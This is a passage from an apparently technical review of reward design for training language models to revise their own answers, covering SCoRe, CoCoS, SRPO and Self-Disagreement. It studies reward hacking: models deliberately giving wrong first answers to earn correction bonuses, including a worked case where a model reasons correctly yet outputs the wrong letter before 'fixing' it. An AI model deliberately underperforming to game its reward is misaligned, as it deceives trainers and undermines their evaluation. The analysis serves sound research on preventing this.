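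A model can move from the first situation to the second by genuinely improving. In the first group, the strongest update is against the pair that was wrong twice, so the model learns to leave fewer errors uncorrected. Its correction rate then rises towards the point where the reward favours wrong first answers. The same four-and-four group would produce no update if the reward were r2 alone, and the signs would be reversed under the printed SRPO reward.

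The third group represents a question that the model has mastered. If all eight pairs were right twice, every advantage would be zero. But if the model slips on one first answer and then corrects it, the group's only training signal favors answering wrong first. GRPO amplifies this signal by dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages about +2.6 for the corrected pair and −0.4 for each of the others. Because this group contains only two different rewards, those advantages would be the same if the bonus were a tenth as large. Mastered questions also become more common as training continues, so a growing share of the update can come from the flip bonus. This may explain why an exploit can appear after a long period of normal training, though no experiment has tested it.

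### The collapse with fixed rewards

The clearest comparison comes from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, which proposes a reward that adapts during training. To show why a fixed reward is a problem, they first used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with two fixed rewards. One gave a higher reward for changing a wrong first answer to a right one than for being right both times, and the other did the opposite. The training questions came from three collections that cover mathematics, science, charts and natural images, according to the paper's 2025 preprint.

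When the reward for correcting a wrong answer was larger than the reward for keeping a right one, the accuracy of first answers on the validation set collapsed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give wrong first answers to get the larger reward for correcting them. When the reward for keeping a right answer was larger, first-answer accuracy did not collapse, but revision hardly improved the answers. Wang and colleagues report only which reward was larger in each case, which is not enough to calculate a threshold.

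An ablation in the same paper tests the case in between, k = 0, with a fixed reward of 1 for any right revised answer and −1 for any wrong one. Over eight benchmarks, the first answers averaged 55.1% and the revised answers 53.8%. The untrained model's first answers averaged 55.4%, so this reward left first answers almost unchanged, but it didn't teach the model to improve them by revising.

These results fit the inequality because first answers collapsed only under the reward that scores wrong-to-right above right-to-right. They also make the designer's choice look worse than it is, since Bao and colleagues' model learned to revise under a reward table that scored right-to-right highest.

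### A wrong letter after correct reasoning

A falling accuracy curve alone cannot distinguish sabotage from a general loss of ability. The best evidence that a model gave a worse answer than it was capable of is an example from Ding and colleagues.

The example comes from the run in which the model began to give wrong first answers after about 200 steps. The researchers had fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 examples of the two-answer format, then trained it on ViRL-39k, a set of questions about images, with their version of the SRPO table as the reward. They switched off their method of adding artificial corrections to isolate the effect of the reward.

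In the example, the ratio of line AB to line AC is 2:5, AC is 25, and the model must find AB. The model divides 25 by 5, multiplies by 2, and gets 10. It checks the ratio and writes that the correct answer is (B) 10, but then gives D as its final answer. After the marker that begins the revision, it solves the problem again in nearly the same way and answers B. The verifier checks only the final letters, so this pair of answers earns a reward of 1, while answering B both times would have earned 0.75.

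This reward's threshold, 0.75, is the highest in the table among the rewards that can favor sabotage, but it offered little protection because the planted error was easy to undo. The model had left its reasoning intact and changed only the letter at the end, so it was likely to give the correct letter the next time. On such questions s is close to 1. Multiple-choice questions make this especially easy, but something similar is possible in any task where the verifier reads a short final answer.

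One example cannot show how many of the wrong first answers were of this kind. Revised answers also became less accurate in this run, so a designer should not assume that they will stay accurate when a model exploits the reward through its first answer.

### Smaller bonuses, and runs without sabotage

At γ = 0, the reward is the revised program's score minus the first program's score. Training with this reward on the 374 MBPP problems used by Cho and colleagues often lowered the first program's score. A model that never breaks a correct program gets more reward on average by starting with a wrong one, as long as it has any chance of fixing it.

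Even a small bonus for improvement can teach a model to write a bad first answer. Tang and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward whenever the second chart program scored higher than the first, and the model learned to write extremely poor first programs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using GRPO, with groups of eight and one reward for each pair of programs. Two features of the design probably encouraged this behavior. Feedback from running the first program made it easier to repair, and the bonus was the same for any improvement, so a very bad first program made the bonus almost certain. In their best-performing setting, the first program's own score did not count toward the reward. If that was also true of this run, the model lost no reward by writing a bad first program.

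The inequality should also be right about runs in which sabotage did not appear. In Kumar and colleagues' run with α = 1, the first answer received its own reward plus 0.8 times the later one. Its total was

r1 + 0.8 × (2 × r2 − r1) = 1.6 × r2 + 0.2 × r1

The weight on r1 is positive, so a model that keeps its right answers when revising could not increase its reward by deliberately giving a wrong first answer. The run ended in non-correcting collapse, with no sign that the model was doing so.

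Wang and colleagues' own run of SCoRe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a less certain case. The trained model's first answers averaged 51.8% over the eight benchmarks, against 55.4% for the untrained model and 57.0% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Revision raised the average to 54.3%. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, first answers fell from 54.3% before training to 39.4%, and revision recovered 5.9 points. Sabotage would produce results like these, but so could a poorly tuned run, and SCoRe rewards each answer separately, which should remove most of the incentive. Kumar and colleagues found no comparable loss in their own models. First answers improved on MATH and fell only from 53.7% to 52.4% on HumanEval, about two problems out of 164.

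### Why CoCoS kept its first answers

CoCoS at γ = 0.5 fails the test in theory, because it rewards repairing a wrong first program twice as much as being right both times. Yet the trained Qwen model's first programs were correct 45.0% of the time. Cho and colleagues also trained a baseline, Turn-RL, which used the same reward but kept the first program fixed and updated the model only on the revised one. Its first programs were correct 46.4% of the time, a difference of seven problems out of 500 that could easily be due to chance. Across three models and three test sets, CoCoS had better first programs than Turn-RL in seven of nine comparisons.

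The most likely explanation is that the model never became good enough at repair. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 9.0% of the MBPP problems on the first try, repaired another 1.2% and broke no correct programs. With right-or-wrong scoring, a pair that began wrong would therefore have received about 0.01 on average, and a pair that began right 0.5. This difference strongly favours better first programs. By the end, the model repaired 20% of its wrong programs and kept 96% of its right ones, which puts the threshold for the repair rate at 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46. The repair rate had risen but was still less than half of that. At γ = 0, even the starting repair rate of about 1% was enough.

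These averages hide differences between questions. On some problems, the model may well have been able to repair an error every time, so the exploit would already have increased the reward. Planting an error is harder in a program than in a multiple-choice answer, though the misnamed function shows it need not be very hard. A model of 1.5 billion parameters may also be less able than a larger one to give a wrong answer on purpose and recover. When the first program was bad, the second tended to be bad too, and lowering the first score increases the reward at γ = 0.5 only if revision recovers more than half of the loss.

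The training algorithm probably helped as well. Cho and colleagues do not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so a small difference in reward stays small. The KL penalty is a less convincing explanation, because it kept the model close to a starting point that got only 9.0% of first programs right. Their choice of checkpoint would not have screened out sabotage either, since they kept the one with the highest training reward, and a successful exploit raises that reward.

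The result shows that the first answers did not collapse, but not that they were as good as they could have been. Turn-RL is a weak standard because it never trains the first program directly. The other two models give some reason for doubt:

| Model | Untrained, three examples in the prompt | First program after CoCoS | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.8% | 45.0% | 9.2 points |
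| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 46.4% | 48.2% | 12.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.6% | 57.2% | 2.2 points |

Training barely improved the first programs of Qwen and DeepSeek, the two models that gained most from revision, while the weakest model more than doubled its score and ended with the best first programs. The reward may have held back Qwen's and DeepSeek's first programs without making them collapse. However, other differences between the models could produce the same pattern, and only a run trained solely on first programs would show how good those programs could have been.

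For now, γ = 0.5 is best seen as a setting that worked for very small models with little ability to repair their own code. The 8-billion-parameter model in Ding and colleagues' experiment exploited a reward with a higher threshold, so the margin will probably shrink if the CoCoS reward is used with a stronger model.

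## Setting the penalty for spoiling a correct answer

After giving its first answer, the model must decide whether to keep it or change it. That decision depends on two differences in the reward table: how much the reward for wrong-to-right exceeds the reward for wrong-to-wrong, and how much the reward for right-to-right exceeds the reward for right-to-wrong. Together, these differences determine how likely an error must be before changing the answer increases the expected reward. A large negative reward for right-to-wrong flips doesn't always make the model more careful, though designers often add a penalty for that purpose.

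### When changing the answer pays

Let q be the chance that the first answer is right, m the chance that revision repairs a wrong answer, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. Compared with keeping the answer, revising brings a repair with probability (1 − q) × m and a spoiled answer with probability q × d. In all other cases the payment stays the same, so revising pays when

(1 − q) × m × (wrong-to-right − wrong-to-wrong) > q × d × (right-to-right − right-to-wrong)

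The difference on the left is the repair gain, and the difference on the right is the spoiling loss. When the two are equal, the condition reduces to the one in the first section, that rewriting must repair more answers than it spoils. But q can now vary from question to question, so a model that can partly identify which answers are doubtful can revise only those.

Suppose q is 0.7, m is 0.3 and d is 0.1. If the reward is r2 alone, revising gains 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on average from fixing wrong answers and loses 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 from spoiling correct ones, so it raises the expected reward. If the reward for going from right to wrong is −1 instead of 0, the expected loss doubles to 0.14 and the model should keep its first answer.

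Dividing the spoiling loss by the repair gain gives a penalty ratio, and the rule becomes

q < m ÷ (m + ratio × d)

The table shows the highest q at which revising still raises the expected reward. On a yes/no question, changing a wrong answer always corrects it and changing a correct answer always spoils it, so m and d are both 1.

| Penalty ratio | Careful reviser (m = 0.3, d = 0.1) | Careless reviser (m = 0.1, d = 0.3) | Yes/no question (m = d = 1) |
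|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 40% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 33% |
| 10 | 23% | 3% | 9% |

The careless reviser resembles Gemini 1.5 Flash before SCoRe training, when its revisions on MATH repaired 9.7% of wrong answers and spoiled 30% of right ones. At a ratio of 1, those rates give a limit of 24%. After training, the rates were 14.5% and 2.3%, which give a limit of 86%. These rates only approximate m and d, because they include answers that the model chose to leave alone. Still, the comparison suggests that a model's skill at revising can matter as much as the rewards and penalties.

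### SCoRe's heavy penalty

Kumar and colleagues write that their progress bonus assigns a "heavy negative penalty" to changing a right answer to a wrong one. With α = 10, the reward for the revised answer is 1 if the model keeps a right answer and −10 if it spoils one, a loss of 11. But repairing a wrong answer raises that reward from 0 to 11, an equal gain. The ratio of loss to gain is therefore 1, the same as for r2 alone.

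The ratio is also 1 in both versions of the SRPO table, the one Ding and colleagues used and the one Wan and colleagues printed, because neither has the product term. SCoRe made spoiled answers much rarer even though it weighted them no more heavily than repairs.

### Doubling the spoiling loss

*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does change the ratio. Its method, CIPO, shows the model one of its own earlier solutions, labeled "correctness unknown", and asks for a new one. A right new solution earns 1. A wrong one earns 0 if the earlier solution was also wrong, and −1 if the earlier solution was right. Spoiling a right answer therefore loses twice as much reward as repairing a wrong one gains. By the rule, a careful reviser should now leave its answer alone once it is more than 60% sure of it, instead of 75%.

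Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with and without this penalty. Without it, the average over six benchmarks fell from 64.4% to 57.4%, which was below the 59.8% that ordinary GRPO reached. Removing any other single component caused a smaller drop. They conclude that the penalty prevents over-correction. But the benchmarks score single answers to new problems, and the ablation doesn't include flip rates, so it doesn't show whether the model became more careful when revising.

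The published algorithm also makes it hard to see how the penalty could work as described. CIPO compares eight new solutions that all start from the same earlier one. If that earlier solution was right, each new one gets a reward of either 1 or −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these rewards give the same advantages as 1 and 0 would, so the penalty cancels out.

The penalty can still have an effect through another part of the method. CIPO adjusts the share of right solutions among those it replays, aiming for an average reward of 0.80 on the right ones. With the penalty, the average falls below that target once the model spoils more than 10% of right solutions, compared with 20% without it. The penalty therefore makes the trainer show the model more right solutions to preserve, and this may have produced the gain, unless the training code differs from the published algorithm.

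A similar problem arises when a model may decline to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ), known as Chow's threshold. The rule for changing a yes/no answer has the same form, with the penalty ratio in place of λ. The paper finds that when few samples in a group contain an answer, dividing by the standard deviation turns any penalty into an effective penalty of 1, so the learned threshold moves to one half.

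In revision, too, this division makes the size of the penalty irrelevant unless a group contains at least three different rewards. A designer who wants the penalty to have its intended weight should avoid the division or check how many groups meet this condition.

### Giving up a right answer and refusing a valid correction

A model that reconsiders its answer can abandon a right answer, which Abbasloo and Cheng call capitulation, or refuse a valid correction, which they call stubbornness. A penalty for right-to-wrong flips applies only to capitulation. As the penalty grows, the limit on q falls towards zero, and the safest policy is never to change an answer, which avoids the penalty but also leaves every wrong answer uncorrected. Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned model with no flips in either direction behaved this way without a penalty.

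Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They trained some models only to resist persuasion towards wrong answers, others only to accept persuasion towards right ones, and others to do both. Training only for resistance helped the models resist wrong arguments but left them unable to accept right ones. Training only for acceptance generally had the opposite effect. The models trained for both had the best overall accuracy on a balanced set of the two kinds of persuasion.

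Prompts can also shift a model between the two errors. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measures how well models keep right answers and repair wrong ones, and finds a trade-off between the two when instructions or examples in the prompt change the model's behavior. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gave 11 models five different instructions to revise the same first answers to yes/no questions. Average accuracy fell under all five instructions, but it fell least under the neutral wording. More forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

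The penalty ratio directly sets only how readily the model changes its answers. A designer therefore has to distinguish this readiness from the model's judgment, which is whether it changes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones.

Better judgment could reduce both errors at once, and some evidence suggests that they don't come from a single tendency. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which wrong answers the model would correct after a user pushed back. When the model had 1,024 tokens for its reply, adding the probe's score to the model's confidence in its first answer did not improve predictions of which right answers it would abandon. If the same signal drove both behaviors, the score should have improved those predictions.

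One way to train judgment is to make the model judge its answer before changing it. In *PAG* (2025), the model checks its first answer and revises only if the check finds it wrong. A variant that always wrote a revision soon stopped changing its answers, much like the collapse described in the first section. Self-Disagreement, Abbasloo and Cheng's proposed method, also requires an explicit judgment, but the model judges an argument against its answer.

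### How Self-Disagreement works

Each training exchange has three turns, all written by the same model:

1. The model answers the question. This first answer is the thesis.
2. In a separate context, the model argues against the thesis and gives an answer of its own. This is the antithesis.
3. The model returns to its original role, reads the antithesis, and gives a verdict on whether the opposing answer is correct. It then writes its revised answer, the synthesis.

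In the opposing turn, the model receives the question and the thesis but not the stored solution, and is instructed to dispute the thesis even when it appears correct. If the model met opposition only when it was wrong, it could learn to give in every time. The trainer never rewards the opposing turn or updates the model on it, so the model has no incentive to argue badly on purpose. The task differs from plain intrinsic self-correction because the model reads an argument before revising, but the argument does not reliably indicate which answer is right.

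With r1 for the thesis and r2 for the synthesis, the total reward, or return, is

R = β × r2 + 0.4 × (verdict right) + 1 × r1 − 0.5 × (capitulation) − 0.5 × (stubbornness) − 0.1 × (format errors)

Capitulation means a right thesis followed by a wrong synthesis. Stubbornness means that the thesis and synthesis were both wrong although the antithesis was right. The multiplier β is 2 when the thesis and antithesis are both wrong, since the model then has to find a new answer, and 1 otherwise. If the thesis or the verdict is unreadable, the return is −0.75 regardless of everything else. A later section covers the reward for a right first answer, along with the methods for protecting that answer.

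Leaving out the verdict and format terms, the formula gives these payments:

| | Revised answer right | Revised answer wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| First answer wrong, opposing answer right | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The paired penalties make the first two differences equal. When exactly one of the two answers is right, the model should adopt the opposing one if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. With the capitulation penalty alone, the difference in the second row would fall to 1, and that threshold would rise to 60%. Abbasloo and Cheng argue for the pairing because penalizing only capitulation "would buy stability at the cost of revisability".

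Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B were trained with GRPO on 476 questions that the untrained model answered correctly more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time.

### Results under challenge

The main test has 327 questions and 17 challengers: 15 outside models, a frozen copy of the untrained model, and the model's own critique. The model answers once, each challenger argues against that answer, and the model then gives a final answer. The holding and yielding rates both measure how often the final answer is right. The holding rate covers cases where the model's first answer was right and the challenger's was wrong, and the yielding rate covers the reverse.

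| Model | Training | Holding rate | Yielding rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.3% | 84.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 25.1% | 93.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | SCoRe | 28.9% | 90.2% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Self-Disagreement | 89.5% | 55.4% | 67.4% |

The untrained models gave in to most challenges, right or wrong, and training with SCoRe barely changed this. Abbasloo and Cheng ran SCoRe themselves on the same questions, with both of its stages and α = 10. On nine public benchmarks, where each model faced its own counterargument, SCoRe raised Qwen's final accuracy from 50.0% to 53.2%. Self-Disagreement reached 55.9%. When every model instead received the same first answer and the same counterargument from Gemini-3.8-flash, the SCoRe model scored 51.6%,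 the untrained model 52.3% and the Self-Disagreement model 66.4%. SCoRe's gain on the benchmarks therefore seems to come mostly from better first answers.

This is a demanding test for SCoRe, which never shows the model an opposing argument during training. The result suggests that learning to revise alone does not prepare a model for disagreement, even with a large penalty for spoiling right answers. It doesn't contradict the gains that Kumar and colleagues measured when the model simply reread its work. A penalty can teach a model to resist only the kinds of pressure that it meets in training. When Abbasloo and Cheng trained a model to reread its answer with a penalty for capitulation but no opposing argument, the holding rate on Qwen was 48.5%, slightly below that of the untrained model.

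### Balance and judgment

Self-Disagreement changed the balance a great deal. To see whether it also improved judgment, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the untrained model's first answers and the same 17 counterarguments to each. The average of the holding and yielding rates is a simple measure of judgment, because a model that always holds or always yields scores 50%. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

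| Training | Holding rate | Yielding rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% | 68.9% |
| Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Self-Disagreement, stubbornness penalty of 2 | 84.1% | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Self-Disagreement, verdict required but unpaid | 83.2% | 65.9% | 74.6% |

On Qwen, the average rose by about 5 points, much less than the 36-point rise in the holding rate. On Gemma, it rose from 59.0% to 76.2%, compared with 62.5% for SCoRe. So judgment improved on both models, but most of the change on Qwen was a shift towards holding.

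A second experiment supports the claim that judgment improved. The researchers biased the untrained model towards its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained one. On benchmark questions where exactly one side was right, the trained model's average was still 7 to 10 points higher on Gemma and 10 to 18 points higher on Qwen. The Qwen comparison needed stronger biases than the researchers had planned.

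Raising the stubbornness penalty made the model yield more often without improving its judgment. The increase from 0.5 to 2 doubles the second difference in the return from 1.5 to 3, so the model should adopt an opposing answer that is only 33% likely to be right. The model yielded 6.5 points more often and held 5.3 points less often. The average hardly changed, rising 0.6 points with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +1.6, and the odds ratio between holding when right and holding when wrong got slightly worse. This result comes from two training runs, and the return for unreadable output was also lowered from −0.75 to −2.25, but it fits the rule well.

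Rewarding the verdict had a similar effect. It raised the holding rate by 6.2 points and lowered the yielding rate by 7.6, with no clear change in the average.

It is less certain whether the two penalties need to be equal, because no run removes only the stubbornness penalty. The closest comparison replaces both penalties with −0.5 for capitulating, −0.5 for adopting a wrong opposing answer and +0.3 for a correction the model makes itself. It also halves the reward for the first answer. Final accuracy was 71.9%, against 72.2% for the standard return, a difference of one question in 327. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the comparison omits holding and yielding rates, so the unpaired version may have been more stubborn without losing accuracy overall.

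Abbasloo and Cheng tested the model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues released from their balanced training, and it also gained on one side of the trade-off while losing on the other. Compared with the Llama-3.1-8B model it started from, its rate of holding rose by 15.1 points and its rate of yielding fell by 14.7, so the average of the two barely changed. Self-Disagreement raised that average by 5.9 points from the same starting model. The two methods used different training data, and balanced training targeted short factual questions rather than multi-step problems.

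### The cost of holding firm

After Self-Disagreement, both models accept a valid correction only slightly more than half the time. The yielding rate fell by about 31 points for Qwen and about 38 for Gemma. Final accuracy still rose, partly because the test contains more cases where holding is correct than cases where yielding is correct (41% versus 13% of all cases for the trained Qwen model).

The result could reverse with a different mix of disputes. In the test with identical exchanges, training made Qwen hold 36.0 points more often and yield 25.7 points less often. Among disputes where exactly one side is right, the untrained model would therefore do better if the challenger were right more than 58% of the time. For Gemma, the threshold is 68%. Abbasloo and Cheng's results contain one such reversal. Against GPT-5.6-sol, the challenger that gave the untrained models their highest scores,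 untrained Gemma finished with 76.3% of answers right and the trained version with 72.3%.

A designer should therefore base the penalties on the disagreements the model will face in use. It makes sense to penalize capitulation more than stubbornness if most objections will come from people or programs that know less than the model, and to penalize stubbornness more if they will come from experts or stronger models.

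## Deciding which answer each reward is credited to

A reward table sets the reward for each pair of answers, but the trainer must also decide which answer's tokens that reward reinforces. The same table can be safe under one choice and exploitable under another, and SCoRe is the clearest example. If both answers were credited with SCoRe's summed rewards, the model would be rewarded for deliberately making errors in its first answer and correcting them in the second. Kumar and colleagues trained with these rewards and their model's first answers did not collapse, probably because they never credited the first answer with any of the improvement bonus.

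### The update for each answer

Write g1 for the direction that makes the sampled first answer more likely, ∇ log π(first answer | question). Write g2 for the direction that makes the sampled revised answer more likely, given the question and the first answer. Under whole-episode credit, a pair with combined reward R changes the weights in proportion to

(R − baseline) × (g1 + g2)

Under per-answer credit, each answer has its own reward and its own baseline:

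(R1 − baseline 1) × g1 + (R2 − baseline 2) × g2

Cho and colleagues use the first form for CoCoS. SCoRe uses the second, with R1 = r1 and R2 = 11 × r2 − 10 × r1.

The difference is easiest to see in the group of eight pairs used earlier to compare reward tables, with five pairs right both times, one repaired and two wrong both times. These are the advantages under SCoRe's payments, with the average of the other seven pairs as the baseline:

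| Pair | First answer, per-answer credit | Revised answer, per-answer credit | Both answers, whole-episode credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice (5 pairs) | +0.43 | −1.14 | −0.71 |
| Repaired (1 pair) | −0.71 | +10.29 | +9.57 |
| Wrong twice (2 pairs) | −0.71 | −2.29 | −3.00 |

Each whole-episode advantage is the sum of the two per-answer advantages. Per-answer credit makes the wrong first answer in the repaired pair less likely and its correction much more likely. Whole-episode credit reinforces both with the same large number, and it makes the five right first answers less likely. (Per-answer credit also gives −1.14 to revised answers that preserved a right answer. That is sampling noise, which the large penalties for spoiled answers offset over many groups.)

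The results on HumanEval suggest that this mattered in practice. After SCoRe training, the model repaired about 32% of its wrong programs and kept 94.3% of its right ones. Under whole-episode credit, a wrong first program would have received 0.32 × 11 = 3.5 on average, and a right one 0.943 × 11 − 9 = 1.4. Under per-answer credit, a wrong first program receives 0 and a right one receives 1. The repair and retention rates come from test problems, so they only approximate the rates in training, but whole-episode credit would have given the model a strong incentive to get its first program wrong.

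### The discount in SCoRe's appendix

The main text of the SCoRe paper doesn't make this choice clear. It describes the second stage as maximising the sum of the rewards for both answers, and the exact gradient of that sum credits the first answer with both rewards. Only an appendix explains that Kumar and colleagues "used only the instantaneous reward", which they describe as a discount factor of 0. A discount factor multiplies later rewards when they are credited to an earlier action, so at 0 the first answer is credited only with its own reward, r1. A designer who implements the objective as printed and misses the appendix gets the exploitable version.

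With α = 10 and any other discount, the first answer would earn

r1 + discount × (11 × r2 − 10 × r1) = (1 − 10 × discount) × r1 + 11 × discount × r2

| Discount | First answer earns | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r1 | none, since r2 does not count |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × r2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 × r2 − r1 | −0.45 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 × r2 − 7 × r1 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 11 × r2 − 9 × r1 | −0.82 |

The weight on r1 turns negative when the discount times α exceeds 1. With SCoRe's α, that happens at a discount just above 0.1. A discount of 0.2 gives the first answer nearly the same incentive as CoCoS does.

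The α = 1 run described earlier, which ended in collapse, used a discount of 0.8. It shows that crediting the first answer with later success does not prevent collapse. The exploit could not have appeared in this run, because 0.8 × 1 is below 1. A run with a discount of 0.8 and α = 10 would have tested for the exploit, but Kumar and colleagues do not report one.

SCoRe and CoCoS both call γ a discount factor, but a designer who copied γ = 0 from one paper to the other would get the opposite result. SCoRe uses γ to weight later rewards. At γ = 0, the first answer earns only its own mark, which is the safest setting. In CoCoS, Cho and colleagues use γ to reduce the weight on the first program's score. At γ = 0, both programs earn r2 − r1, and the first program's score often fell under this setting.

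Cho and colleagues attribute SCoRe's protection against this exploit to its KL penalty. But that penalty is strict only in the first stage. In the second stage, where the bonus applies, only the light general penalty remains, so the discount of 0 probably provides most of the protection there.

### What the progress bonus does to the revised answer

The progress bonus subtracts α × r1 from the revised answer's reward, but with per-answer credit this subtraction has no effect on the average update. The derivation below uses the published formulas. Kumar and colleagues do not make this claim, and they describe the bonus as a way to steer training away from collapse.

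By the time the model writes its revised answer, the first answer is finished and r1 is a fixed number. For that question and that first answer, the probabilities of all possible revised answers add up to 1. A change in the weights that makes some of them more likely must make others less likely by the same total. Averaged over the revised answers the model might sample, g2 is therefore exactly zero:

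average of g2 = Σ π × ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0

Multiplying g2 by the fixed number α × r1 leaves the average at zero. The subtracted term works as a baseline, and the average update for SCoRe's second stage, leaving aside the KL penalty, is

average of (r1 × g1) + (1 + α) × average of (r2 × g2)

With α = 10, the bonus amounts to multiplying the revised answer's ordinary reward by 11.

For example, suppose the first answer is right and the model keeps it right 90% of the time. SCoRe gives the revised answer a reward of 1 if it stays right and −10 if it becomes wrong, an average of −0.1. Relative to that average, the two rewards are +1.1 and −9.9. If the reward were 11 × r2 instead, the two outcomes would get 11 and 0, an average of 9.9, so the rewards relative to the average would again be +1.1 and −9.9.

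The derivation assumes that the trainer samples from the current model and uses a baseline that doesn't depend on the revised answer being scored. It also assumes that the trainer doesn't clip large updates, divide by the answer's length, or divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. SCoRe's algorithm, a version of REINFORCE, largely meets these conditions. GRPO does not, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which the subtracted term changes, and this rescales every advantage in the group.

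Under whole-episode credit, the same term also multiplies g1. It does not average out there, as it does for the revised answer, because r1 depends on which first answer the model wrote. The term therefore penalises right first answers. A right first answer earns 11h − 9 on average and a wrong one earns 11s, where h and s are, as before, the chances of ending with a right answer after starting right and after starting wrong.

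If the subtraction changes nothing on average, the bonus can still help in two ways. First, the multiplier makes the revised answer count 11 times as much as the first answer in the update, and makes the KL penalty on the revised answer 11 times weaker relative to the reward. Second, the subtraction reduces noise. With a reward of 11 × r2 and the trained SCoRe model's repair and spoiling rates on MATH, revised answers would earn 10.7 on average after a right first answer and 1.6 after a wrong one. That gap of 9.1 mostly reflects whether the first answer was right. Subtracting 10 × r1 reduces it to 0.9. At the start of training, when the model still spoiled 30% of its right answers, the subtraction would have cut the gap from 6.6 to 3.4. With a smaller gap, flips between right and wrong stand out more in each batch, which probably matters when they are rare.

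If the derivation holds, SCoRe's test with and without the bonus mainly compared a weight of 11 on revised answers with a weight of 1. A run that rewarded the first answer with r1 and the revised one with 11 × r2 would show whether the difference r2 − r1 does more than reduce noise, but Kumar and colleagues do not report one.

CoCoS uses the reward r2 − 0.5 × r1 with whole-episode credit and does not divide by the standard deviation. The derivation therefore gives the revised program the same average update at every γ. Moving γ from 1 to 0.5 can change the average update only through the first program, by giving a correct one less reward. Yet Cho and colleagues found that the model learned to correct itself at 0.5 but not at 1. Lower noise may explain this, or the weaker reward for correct first programs may have left the model with more errors to practise on. The earlier comparison of first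 programs across three models also gave reason to suspect the second explanation, but the published results cannot distinguish between the two.

### First answers in a second run of SCoRe

The best independent check on SCoRe's first answers comes from Abbasloo and Cheng, who trained each of their two models three times with α = 10. They write that rewards are "per turn, with no discounting across turns". The words "per turn" and their results both suggest that each answer is credited only with its own reward, although "no discounting" could also mean a discount of 1, which would credit the first answer with the second answer's reward as well.

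Averaged over nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% on Gemma-2 9B. Models trained on the same questions with a reward for a single answer reached 54.1% and 37.0%, respectively. On Qwen, training the model to revise did not lower first-answer accuracy compared with single-answer training.

On Gemma, SCoRe's first answers ended about 4 points below the single-answer model's and varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points compared with 0.4. The gap was largest on SAT mathematics questions, where SCoRe averaged 66.7% and the single-answer model 85.2%. SCoRe's schedule could explain much of this. Gemma trained for only 100 steps, and for the first 50 SCoRe deliberately kept first answers close to the untrained model's. About 5% of SCoRe's first answers during Gemma's training were also unreadable, compared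 with under 2% for the other methods. Both problems could occur even if the model had not learned to plant errors in its first answers.

In these runs, two models from different families improved their first answers even with a large progress bonus. This does not prove that per-answer credit is the reason, because Abbasloo and Cheng do not report the matching run with α = 10 and whole-episode credit. Wang and colleagues' run of SCoRe is an exception, because first answers got worse. One possible explanation is that the first answer was mistakenly credited with the bonus.

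### Leaving the first answer out of the update

A trainer can go further than separate rewards and avoid training on the first answer at all, which is called masking. The model still generates the first answer and takes it as input when revising, but the trainer sets the contribution of that answer's tokens to the update to zero.

In the first stage of training their chart-to-code model, Tang and colleagues have the model write one first program for each chart, then sample eight revisions of it. All eight revisions have the same r1, so subtracting any multiple of r1 shifts their rewards equally and leaves their advantages unchanged, even after division by the standard deviation. Sharing the first program does exactly what SCoRe's subtraction does approximately, because each revision is compared only with other revisions of the same program. The model writes a new first program each time a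 chart comes up, so the programs it has to improve get better as training continues.

The first programs improved during this stage even though the trainer never updated the model on them. First answers also improved when Kumar and colleagues trained only on revised answers. Masking therefore removes the direct reward for a wrong first answer, but the quality of first answers can still change.

That indirect improvement may not be enough. Turn-RL, the CoCoS baseline that trains only the revised program, allows a fairly direct comparison of masking with whole-episode credit. These are the MBPP results, with first-program accuracy followed by revised accuracy:

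| Model | Turn-RL (revised program only) | CoCoS (both programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.4% → 48.6% | 45.0% → 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 36.4% → 55.4% | 48.2% → 60.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% → 16.4% | 57.2% → 59.4% |

All three models had higher final accuracy under CoCoS than under Turn-RL. DeepSeek gained 19.0 points from revision under Turn-RL, more than any model gained under CoCoS, but its first programs were much weaker and its final accuracy was 5 points lower than under CoCoS. Llama barely learned anything under Turn-RL. At least for these very small models, training the first answer was worth the risk of the exploit. This suggests using masking for part of the training and then removing it.

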